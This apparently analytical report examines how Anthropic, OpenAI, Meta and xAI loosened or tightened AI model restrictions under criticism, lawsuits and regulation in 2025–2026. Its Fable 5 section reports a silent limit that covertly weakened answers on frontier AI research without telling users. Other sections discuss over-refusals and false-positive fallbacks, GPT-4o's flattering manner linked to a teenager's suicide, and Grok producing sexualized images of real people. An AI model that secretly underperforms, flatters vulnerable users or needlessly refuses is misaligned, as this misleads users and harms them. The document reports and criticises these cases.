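Much of the anger was about secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, found the visible limits on biology and security frustrating but thought Anthropic was within its rights and consistent in imposing them. He wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned AI." He asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to downgrade requests about AI research, as it did for biology and security.

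Anthropic said that a visible limit takes time to make robust because people can probe it. With a silent limit, it said, it could target more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives. The trade-off is real, but the 0.03% estimate leaves out most of the people affected. An AI researcher who got a poor answer from Fable 5 could not tell whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened the answer on purpose, so the limit cast doubt on many answers it never touched.

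Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee who had co-led its effort to build an AI scientist, objected to the limit's reach. He imagined a researcher using AI to study Alzheimer's disease who finds Claude "becoming a bit dumb" about the AI part of the work. By Anthropic's description, the silent limit covered things like the systems that spread a language model's training across many chips, and most AI work in a study like this fell outside it. The visible biology classifier would have caused the researcher more trouble. But scientists can use much of the same software to train language models and protein models, so a classifier meant to limit work on the first could easily confuse the two. Anthropic acknowledges in its current guide for programmers, *Refusals and fallback*, that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the limit.

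Secrecy also makes such mistakes harder to correct. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and uses these reports to narrow its classifiers, but users can't report a block they don't know about. The company could have looked for mistakes itself, since it stores Fable prompts and answers partly to find false positives, but its staff would not always have known what the requests were for.

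Lambert also thought the limit would make AI less safe. He considers it important for safety that people outside the leading companies understand how AI works and can build it themselves, and he could no longer trust the best public model to help with that. The limit didn't take away the models these researchers already had, but they would still have fallen behind researchers at Anthropic, who could use the new model without this limit.

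The most damaging accusation was that Anthropic was protecting itself from competitors. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy "massively and profoundly raises the status" of the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. In his view, this both advanced the frontier and concentrated power.

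Howard suggested the reverse, that the company with the best model should not use it to develop frontier AI but everyone else should be allowed to. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. It would stop only until another company used the model to catch up and move ahead. That company would then have to accept the same restriction, so the plan needs each new leader to agree, and Anthropic could not have arranged that alone.

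Howard's criticism is more convincing than his plan. Anthropic said it was worried about the overall pace of AI development, but it exempted its own research. It could reply that it was particularly concerned about developers with weaker safeguards, but critics would then have to accept Anthropic's own judgment that its safeguards are better. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic had argued a week before the launch that the world should have the option to slow AI development, but it would not pause alone because less cautious developers could catch up. The silent limit is consistent with that position, and also with the simpler explanation that Anthropic did not want to help its competitors.

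Mowshowitz gave the best defense of the limit in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He considered the secrecy a serious mistake but the limit itself legitimate, arguing that Anthropic has good reasons not to want others to build frontier models with its best model, even if some of them are competitive. This is convincing as a defense of a business decision, since companies rarely have a duty to help their rivals. But it doesn't address Ball's complaint that Anthropic had presented a business decision as a safety measure.

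### The reversal and its price

Anthropic gave in late on June 10, the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it told reporters, and apologized. It promised that flagged requests about building frontier language models would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as security and biology requests did. Programmers who used the model directly would get a refusal with the reason. This was close to what Lambert had asked for.

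Criticism led Anthropic to be more open about the limit, but the visible version probably stopped more harmless work. Anthropic had chosen a silent limit partly because it could be narrow, and it now warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible one. It did not say how many more. In the rewritten system card, Anthropic still describes the limit as narrow and maintains that most AI research should be unaffected, but it no longer includes the estimate of 0.03%.

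Anthropic changed the policy but kept the limit, and it did not take up Howard's proposal to restrict its own use. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wrote that it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

This is the change to Fable that criticism most clearly caused. Better engineering doesn't explain it, because Anthropic can't have made its classifiers much better overnight and said the new version would make more mistakes. Commercial interest probably played a part, since programmers are among Anthropic's most important customers and the company was preparing its share offering. But the criticism was what threatened the company's reputation with those customers and investors.

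Anthropic also made the criticism possible by disclosing the limit. If it had left one passage out of a 319-page document, outsiders might have taken months to notice the limit, because Fable 5 would still have given plausible answers. Public pressure therefore works best on the companies that publish the most about their restrictions. Another company could wrongly conclude that it should disclose less, which would be risky because an employee could reveal a hidden limit and the outcry would then be worse.

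The reversal did not fully restore trust, and in November Anthropic had to deny Pietro Schirano's accusation of hidden sabotage. Even a true denial will be less convincing from a company that has silently weakened answers before.

### The biology update

A government order took Fable 5 off the market on June 12, just after the visible version of the limit arrived. On August 7, after the model had returned, Anthropic announced a new classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Users could now get Fable 5's own answers to most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical work.

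The classifier relies on written rules about what to block and allow. Anthropic rewrote these rules with advice from experts inside and outside the company, describing harmless uses in much more detail. It then produced new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

If people kept asking the same mix of questions, and the new classifier caught dangerous requests as reliably as the old one, then at least 85 of every 100 earlier biology fallbacks came from requests that Anthropic later allowed. The size of the reduction shows how much legitimate use Anthropic had given up to avoid a delay.

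In August, Anthropic applied the 85% figure to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September its *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The September version would mean a smaller overall reduction, because the classifier continued to block professional research. Anthropic did not say in either announcement how often dangerous requests got through before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier became more accurate or just more lenient.

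After the update, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The update helped patients, students and doctors much more than it helped biologists.

### Access for life scientists

Anthropic offered biologists gated access. At launch, it promised that some biomedical researchers and companies could join a vetted program "in the coming weeks." By September 1, twelve weeks after launch, it had enrolled the first participants in the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. The suspension in June probably caused some of the delay.

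Members of the program can use Mythos for professional research with looser biology safeguards, while its other safeguards stay in place. At first, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to US organizations. By November it had expanded the program, and it now invites life scientists to apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

The scientists left waiting for access could lose a great deal. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 biological targets, an early step in making many drugs, and nearly half of its designs worked in laboratory tests. Anthropic says the usual rate is 10% to 15%. A drug researcher outside the program had to use a weaker model or go to a competitor.

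Meanwhile, Anthropic was using its best models for life science research itself. Its *Claude accelerates protein design* presents results from a combination of Mythos and Opus models, and notes that the company was still blocking customers from using its most capable model for such research. Howard's complaint about AI research applies here too, though less strongly. Anthropic knows what its own scientists are doing but can't know what an anonymous customer is doing. It was also planning to give outside scientists access, whereas it has announced no program to let rival AI developers use Fable for frontier research.

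### Looser security limits in September

Fable 5.1, released on September 1, brought the largest change to the cybersecurity limits. Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the security safeguards than with Fable 5 just before the change. Fable 5's safeguards then included a classifier added in July that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, flagged harmless programming requests more often. Some of the 60% reduction therefore probably reversed an earlier increase.

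Another part came from dropping a restriction. Fable 5.1 may search source code, the text that programmers write, for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 could not be used to do. Anthropic still blocks exploit development, trial attacks on computer systems, and searches for flaws in finished programs whose source code is not available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that its classifiers also make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch. The company has not said how much of the 60% came from the dropped restriction and how much from better engineering.

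Anthropic's decision to let everyone search for vulnerabilities is easier to defend than it looks, even though it came less than five months after the company withheld Mythos Preview. Anthropic still blocked exploits, which had worried its researchers more than discovery. Defenders had also had several months to fix what Mythos Preview found. And Opus 5, another Anthropic model, already allowed the same searches, so the limit on Fable meant customers had to use a weaker tool for a permitted task.

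The risk remains, since an attacker also has to find a flaw before using it. Anthropic therefore gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin than Opus 5, and its classifiers are still more likely to interrupt a user than Opus 5's. The margin measurably lowers performance. On one test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scores 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scores 60.9%.

The timing also suggests a commercial motive. Fable 5.1 came out two days before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Axios saw the price cut and accompanying changes as an effort to keep customers. Anthropic was also following a plan it had described to Axios in June, which was to start cautiously and improve the safeguards over time.

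### What still stands

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as keeping strong safeguards on security and biology but costing 20% less than Fable 5.1. The help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* still warns people doing routine security work to expect frequent fallbacks and advises against using Fable for professional biology research.

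The limit on AI development also remains. It covers what Anthropic calls a narrow set of tasks, such as building the systems that train a model across many chips, designing AI chips, and writing basic software for certain unusual chips. Restricting that software matches the national security reason Anthropic gave after the backlash. Flagged requests now visibly fall back to Opus 5, which is more capable than Opus 4.8, the model that answered them in June.

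People whose requests trigger this limit by mistake may have to pay for the refusal. Anthropic charges programmers for some requests it blocks before the model produces any answer, including requests about biology and frontier AI development. It says the charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it chose subjects where false positives are rare. Charging for refusals is a reasonable way to make large-scale attacks more expensive, but a researcher charged for a harmless request pays again if another model answers it.

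Anthropic has clearly become stricter in only one area, distillation. At launch, Opus 4.8 answered requests that were flagged as attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities. Anthropic now blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning, with no fallback, and it added further protections against distillation in September. Most customers will never notice these measures, which affect competitors trying to copy the model.

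### Criticism, engineering or commercial interest?

Anthropic loosened its limits on health questions and everyday security work, which had annoyed the largest number of ordinary customers. It kept or tightened the limits that mainly affect rivals. A company protecting its sales would do this, but so would a company trying to prevent harm, because questions about lab results were never a source of danger.

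Professional biology is a better test, because a limit there turns away paying customers and also blocks work that could be dangerous. Anthropic kept the biology limit for the general public and made researchers apply for access, although it knew that they were frustrated and that its model was unusually good at their work. This is some evidence that commercial interest did not decide everything. The evidence would be stronger if drug researchers made up a large share of Anthropic's business, but outsiders don't know whether they do.

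The table separates the changes that followed the criticism from the causes that could explain them equally well.

| Limit | What changed after the criticism | What did not change | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building frontier language models | Became visible the day after launch, with more false positives expected | Anthropic still limits this work for customers and not for its own staff | Fear of losing programmers' trust, though the criticism caused that fear |
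| Everyday biology and medicine | About 85% fewer fallbacks from August | Some false positives remain | A better classifier, which Anthropic had promised at launch; pressure to keep customers |
| Professional biology | Vetted scientists gained access from September | The public version still blocks most dual-use research | A plan announced at launch; demand from drug companies |
| Cybersecurity | About 60% fewer interruptions in Claude Code from September; searching source code for flaws allowed | Exploit development and trial attacks remain blocked | Better classifiers; time for defenders to fix flaws; competition with OpenAI |
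| Distillation | No loosening; Anthropic tightened this limit | Copying the model remains forbidden | Concern about unsafe copies; protection from competitors |

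## How have limits on sexual content, images and companionship moved under pressure?

The backlash over Fable 5 came mostly from people who wanted fewer limits, or at least visible ones. Critics are more divided over flirting, companionship and photo editing. Some want looser limits and others want tighter ones, and companies have yielded to both, sometimes within days.

### GPT-4o and the people who missed it

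On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model with a warm and often flattering manner, from ChatGPT. Many users were upset, and some compared the removal to losing a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying customers. This was easy because OpenAI still had the model and only needed to add it back to ChatGPT's menu.

On August 26, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that his long conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to his death. That same month, customers were asking for the model back. Both the customers and the family were partly reacting to the model's tendency to agree with people and keep them talking, which is pleasant for most users but may be dangerous for someone in crisis.

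In September, OpenAI began using a stricter model to answer messages that showed acute distress, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. It introduced parental controls on September 29, about five weeks after the lawsuit. OpenAI said this work was already under way, so the lawsuit may have sped up the changes more than it caused them.

Users then complained that ChatGPT was switching models in the middle of emotional but harmless conversations, and that it told them which model was responding only if they asked. Some false alarms were unavoidable. OpenAI estimated in October that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A safeguard that caught all of them but wrongly flagged 1% of everybody else would also switch models for about 8 million people who were in no such danger.

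OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Its fans protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. By then the model had fewer fans, and the lawsuits had made it a liability.

### What happened to ChatGPT's adult mode?

In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive to protect people with mental health problems, and that this had made it less enjoyable for many others. He promised to "treat adult users like adults" and to allow erotica for those who verified their age, starting in December.

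Altman did not cite a rival's product as the reason for the planned adult mode. Two months earlier, shortly after xAI released a flirtatious animated companion, an interviewer had asked him for a decision that was good for the world but not for winning. He answered that OpenAI had not put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT. Some journalists, including TechSpot's, compared the planned adult mode with xAI's Grok, but that comparison is not evidence of OpenAI's motives.

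The plan depended on telling adults from minors. OpenAI began using software to estimate users' ages in January 2026. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ on Hold Indefinitely*, adults complained that it had mistaken them for minors, and OpenAI let them correct the error through an outside verification company. Mistaking minors for adults was more serious. If ChatGPT had 50 million users under 18 and the software took 10% of them for adults, five million minors could use the adult mode. OpenAI could reduce that number by treating more doubtful cases as minors, but then more adults would complain.

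The launch of ChatGPT's adult mode slipped from December to early 2026, and in March OpenAI shelved the mode indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes pushback from staff, investors and advisers. They feared that sexual conversations would expose minors to explicit material and encourage unhealthy attachments, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. One adviser warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy suicide coach." According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The mode still had no launch date in September 2026.

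Competition seems to have helped keep OpenAI's restriction on erotica in place. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode "indefinitely"* (2026) links the pause to OpenAI's wish to focus on its core products as Anthropic and Google caught up. Lifting the restriction would have required OpenAI to build reliable age checks and accept the risk of more lawsuits, burdens that a simple race model leaves out. The programmers and businesses it was competing for also had little use for erotica. OpenAI probably wanted to save money too, since it closed its video app, Sora, in the same week.

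### A stricter ChatGPT for teenagers

OpenAI tightened its limits for minors again on August 18, 2026, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens, the default for users it identifies as 13 to 17. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) lists stricter limits on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit content. OpenAI also bars the teen version from suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user.

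Elgan argues that OpenAI thereby admitted that its product is harmful and that it could make the adult version safer if it wanted to. This doesn't follow for every limit, because societies let adults take many risks that they forbid to children. His argument is stronger for the rule about feelings, because a program that claims to care about its users can mislead adults too, and they seem to lose nothing if it stops making that claim.

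Seven weeks later, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk. Its testers found that the product failed in five areas, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that guardrails OpenAI had promised were not working. A company can therefore respond to criticism quickly with a new restriction that doesn't yet work.

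The lawsuits also continued on October 14, when eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Many of their claims resembled those Meta had settled in August over teenagers' use of social media. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states use the same lawyers and that large parts of their complaints are identical, so these are not eight independent judgments. The same week, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal campaign group, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

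### Meta's chatbots and children

Meta changed its chatbot rules fastest when a journalist asked about them. In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document that permitted the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was real and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A US senator opened an inquiry the next day. Two weeks later, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss romance or self-harm with teenagers.

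The Wall Street Journal had reported in April that Mark Zuckerberg pushed his staff to relax the limits on Meta's chatbots, telling them that he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on this. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. If the report is right, Meta weakened a restriction for fear of losing to rivals, then restored part of it within weeks because of publicity.

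### Grok and the images of real people

xAI made weaker restrictions a selling point. It advertised its chatbot Grok from the start as willing to "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems," partly as an alternative to chatbots that Elon Musk considered too "woke." In 2025 it added a "spicy" mode for making sexual images and videos.

In December 2025, Grok's image tools became available to all users of X, Musk's social network. Many users posted a photograph of a real person and asked Grok to undress that person. The research group AI Forensics sampled images that Grok made around the end of the year. According to Computer Weekly, 53% showed people in "minimal attire," and 81% of those people appeared to be women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. The Center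 for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample, so it is uncertain.

Officials reacted within days. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Musk replied that the British government wanted to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026).

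X gave way in two steps. It first limited Grok's image tools to paying users. This may have deterred some people, because paying makes a user easier to identify, but it also gave people a reason to subscribe. By January 15, within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of real people. LBC quotes the company's statement that this applied to everyone, "including paid subscribers."

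The limit had large gaps. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) cites reporting that the limit did not cover Grok's built-in assistant. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters found that Grok still made sexualized images of people even when users said explicitly that the subjects had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the Grok platform.

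### The official response to Grok

Eleven months after opening its investigation, Ofcom had not announced a finding on whether X broke the law over these images. Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content in October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). During the investigation, it also found that some users who hadn't proved their age could see pornography on X. This problem was not directly related to the Grok reports, and X fixed it immediately. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block a site.

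The European Commission was also still investigating X in December. European law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports that did not mention Grok, although the chatbot was built into the platform. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

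On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies, including xAI, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, quotes Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, who alleges that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to push a "lagging product." He also alleges that Grok's written instructions told it to "assume good intent," and that the paid-only limit just made the abuse profitable. The company says that such images have no place on X or in Grok, and that it promptly tightened its protections and reports offenders to the police.

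In Virginia's complaint, Jones cites competitors' stricter limits as evidence that xAI could have done better. Companies often cite rivals for the opposite purpose, using a competitor's looser product to justify relaxing their own limits. If courts accept Jones's argument, each company that adopts a safeguard will increase the risk for those that don't, which is how a race to the top is supposed to work. But the claim is so far only an allegation, and the argument works best for safeguards that most of the industry already has.

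### Who moved the companies most?

The table lists the changes that companies made or announced. The time for each change starts at the event that began the pressure, except for the adult mode, where it starts at Altman's promise.

| Change | Who pressed for it | Was a rival's product part of the argument? | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI promises to restore GPT-4o, August 2025 | Users | No | About a day |
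| Meta bars romantic chats with teenagers, August 2025 | The press, then a senator | No | About two weeks |
| OpenAI adds parental controls and stricter handling of distress, September 2025 | A bereaved family, through a lawsuit | No | About five weeks |
| X blocks intimate images of real people, January 2026 | Regulators, governments and the press | No, though Virginia later cited stricter rivals | About ten days |
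| OpenAI shelves adult mode, March 2026 | Staff, advisers and investors | Only as competition for other customers | Five months |

Users got the fastest result, but only on a change that had almost no downside for OpenAI. They had less success when they asked it to stop switching models or to keep GPT-4o permanently, and the adults who wanted erotica never got it. There is only weak evidence that restrictions drive customers away, and these outcomes are consistent with that. People angry about limits on emotional conversation may have no better alternative, or may be too few to matter.

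The press mattered most at the start. Reuters exposed Meta's document, and journalists' reporting supplied much of the evidence in the two states' lawsuits against Musk's companies. Publicity alone was enough to make Meta change its rules, but X announced a general limit only after countries had begun to block Grok and Ofcom had opened a case that could lead to a block in Britain.

Regulators and courts got results mainly by threatening penalties. OpenAI and X changed their products long before any judge or regulator ruled against them. Threats work quickly, but a company can satisfy officials with an announcement. X's January limit looked like a success for Ofcom until people tested it. A formal decision takes much longer, but it would let officials check whether a safeguard works and punish the company if it doesn't.

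Rivals' products had little visible influence on any of these decisions, apart from the reported remark by Zuckerberg. They may have played a larger role than is visible, because a company has no reason to admit publicly that it loosened a limit on sexual content to keep up. xAI's marketing was also a form of competition, since Grok was behind its rivals and offered what they refused to provide.

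### Why do identifiable victims produce faster tightening?

Public criticism made OpenAI and X tighten limits that protect particular people, while most criticism of Fable 5's limits on biology and hacking pushed Anthropic to loosen them. The reason for this difference is not that misuse of biology and hacking does less harm.

If Grok alters a woman's photograph to make her appear undressed, she can show the image to a journalist, a regulator or a court. The image is evidence of the harm and of which company's product caused it, and sharing it is already illegal in many countries. Restrictions on biology are meant to prevent harms such as a pandemic, and nobody can bring a case over a pandemic that hasn't happened, but the biologists who are blocked know what they have lost.

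The threat of lawsuits also works poorly against very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose an image tool causes $20 million of harm in a year, and lawsuits and fines make the company pay half of it, or $10 million. Now suppose another feature has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, five times as much. But if the company is worth $50 billion, its expected loss is only $5 million a year. It has half as much financial reason to fix the more dangerous feature, and in almost every year there is no disaster to remind it of the risk.

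Psychology might also play a part, though the legal explanation is better supported. In some experiments, people gave more to help one named person than to help a larger number of anonymous ones. But a review of such studies found only a small effect, and researchers who repeated the best-known experiment found none.

The European Union's response to Grok follows the same pattern. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to change the EU's AI law did not include a ban on tools that undress people in images. Governments and the European Parliament added one in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The two sides reached a deal in May, and the ban took effect on December 2. It also applies to general AI systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such images, according to Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*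 (2026), and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that the same deal postponed broader parts of the law.

The ban was also easier to pass because it required little change from most companies. Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who worked on it, said in Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* that most AI providers already had such measures in place. Broader rules would have required more of companies, giving them more reason to resist. Although the ban passed quickly, nine of the ten most popular websites for undressing people in photographs were still available in the EU a day after it took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

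Dangerous abilities can also harm identifiable victims before they cause a catastrophe. Hugging Face could describe what happened when it was broken into, and OpenAI responded to the break-in by pausing some of Astra's training. No comparable incident has occurred in biology, so restrictions there still depend mostly on what developers and governments expect to happen.

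## Is restricting a capable model itself a wrong?

A company can give in to a bad argument and ignore a good one, so its response to critics doesn't show whether they were right. Some critics think it is wrong to restrict a capable model even if the restriction doesn't hurt the company, while others think it is wrong to release such a model.

This dispute intensified in July 2026. On July 16, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model competitive with Fable 5 on some programming tests. Officials in Washington considered restricting American companies' use of such models. Between July 24 and July 28, the heads of Nvidia, Anthropic and Meta each took a public position on who should have powerful AI.

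### Does withholding a model concentrate power?

In *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, a Wall Street Journal article, Zuckerberg (2026) starts from the premise that people with far more capable AI than everyone else have an advantage. He argues that if only a few institutions have such AI, they will end up with a controlling influence over the economy, science and politics, even if they mean well, but that people can keep one another in check if everyone has it. For example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today.

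The example suits his argument because each side in court can answer the other before anyone is harmed, and a judge decides between them. But an attacker with an engineered virus acts first, and giving everyone else the same AI model doesn't make them immune. Zuckerberg partly accepts this. He thinks full access for everyone is the best protection in most cases, including cybersecurity, but that biological risks call for more coordination between governments and other institutions, which implies that some restrictions may be justified.

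Zuckerberg's balance of power also depends on some people having better AI than others. In Meta's August essay, he writes that the police and the military will have more computing power than criminals and sometimes more advanced models, and that the US government might get new systems first for a while. Somebody has to keep those models from everyone else in the meantime. Meta also plans to auction extra computing power to users, so a rich litigant's AI lawyer could still do more work than a poor litigant's. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future said that Zuckerberg is right about the importance of open models, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

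Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, made the narrower claim that the world needs both closed and open frontier models. He wrote this on July 24 when he shared the industry's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), according to *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The letter argues that a few closed models would be "single points of failure" that can go wrong in ways outsiders can't detect. Its signatories admit that developers lose control of a model's weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

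The letter asks governments to avoid premature limits on open-weight models. It doesn't claim that every company has a duty to release its own models that way, so someone could sign it without objecting to Anthropic's classifiers. OpenAI signed it while selling closed models. Huang also has a commercial interest in open models, and he said openly that more use of AI means selling "a lot more NVIDIA computers" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*). This interest doesn't make his argument wrong, and Anthropic's position suits its business too.

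Dario Amodei replied on July 27 in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities are a public good. But he disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, arguing that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defense would take years even in the best case. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, so that evidence settles the question. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, Huang and Zuckerberg fear a small group of gatekeepers, while Amodei fears that powerful abilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them.

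Amodei also fears concentrated power, but he worries most that an authoritarian government will build the strongest AI. He would keep advanced chips out of China and stop large-scale distillation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that this argument is about which state should have the power, and that it may be good policy but has little to do with safety. The firm also points out that the July break-in at Hugging Face didn't involve open-weight models. Closed models can clearly be dangerous too, though that doesn't make open ones safer.

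Some critics suspect that Anthropic wants to be the gatekeeper. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports a claim that Amodei once said Anthropic might someday be the only private company in the world. The critic who repeated the claim heard it from people he didn't name, so it is weak evidence of what Amodei wants.

The argument from concentrated power is strongest when a company keeps using an ability that it denies to others, as Anthropic does by exempting its own researchers from its limit on frontier AI development. The argument is weak against a classifier that blocks questions about biological weapons, because Anthropic isn't making such weapons and gains no power over anyone by refusing to explain how to make them. When a company holds back a whole model, the strength of the argument depends largely on how long it does so and how it uses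 the model in the meantime.

### What do people lose when a model won't help?

The second argument is that a restriction can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. A biologist blocked from using a model may find a drug later or not at all, and a blocked engineer may leave a flaw in place for an attacker to find. Zuckerberg argues that giving people hacking skills also lets the owners of countless lesser-known systems secure them. He notes that Hugging Face relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities after it was broken into.

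The usual reply is that the same help could enable a disaster. Weighing the harm of a restriction against that risk requires estimating at least three things: how many people the restriction harms, excluding those who get the same help elsewhere; how much it reduces the chance of a disaster, given that some attackers would use a different model; and how bad the disaster would be.

The numbers in this example are invented. A biology restriction causes 100 additional deaths a year by slowing drug research. It also lowers the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic by 1 in 50,000. The pandemic would kill 10 million people, so the restriction prevents an average of 200 deaths a year. The table shows how the result changes with the alternatives people have.

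| Situation | Deaths caused per year | Deaths prevented per year, on average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has an alternative | 100 | 200 | 100 lives saved |
| An open-weight model removes three-quarters of the protection | 100 | 50 | 50 lives lost |
| The same, but gated access restores 80% of the lost research | 20 | 50 | 30 lives saved |

The restriction in the first row breaks even when it lowers the yearly chance of a pandemic by 1 in 100,000. Nobody can measure such a small probability. If experts' estimates of the reduction range from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, the restriction prevents from 10 to 1,000 deaths a year, so people can do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree about whether to keep it.

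One argument for restricting first is that a company can lift a restriction later but can't undo a pandemic. Zuckerberg prefers to wait for evidence and tighten the approach if harmful cases begin to appear. Meanwhile, he would have AI companies keep working to reduce biological risks, and have governments control dangerous materials and speed up the approval of treatments. His approach could work for harms that start small. In *Superintelligence is a dragon*, published in his newsletter Platformer, Casey Newton objects that Zuckerberg never explains how he would handle a harm "we can't iterate our way out of," such as an engineered pandemic.

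But patients who die while a company waits can't be brought back either. Waiting is easiest to defend when the possible disaster is far larger than the steady harm from waiting, and when the company uses the time to improve its safeguards or learn more about the danger. A restriction is much harder to defend if it stays in place for years while nobody tests whether it is still needed.

Counting deaths also ignores the view, which many people hold, that it is worse to help cause a death than to fail to prevent one. A company whose model helps an attacker has contributed to the attack, while a company that turns away a researcher has only declined to help. This distinction gives restrictions some extra support, but less when a company has encouraged researchers to depend on its model and then withdraws it.

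Computer security differs from biology because attacks are common and most do limited damage, so people can learn from experience. Zuckerberg may be right that wide access will make systems safer in the long run. But in the short run, attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to write a fix and get everyone to install it. That supports giving defenders a head start and then widening access, which is roughly how Anthropic treated the search for vulnerabilities.

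The argument that restrictions deny people benefits is therefore strongest against limits on help with everyday medicine and routine security fixes, which is valuable and adds little danger. For the riskiest research, the argument supports fast and fair vetting more than it supports opening the model to everyone.

### Paternalism and censorship

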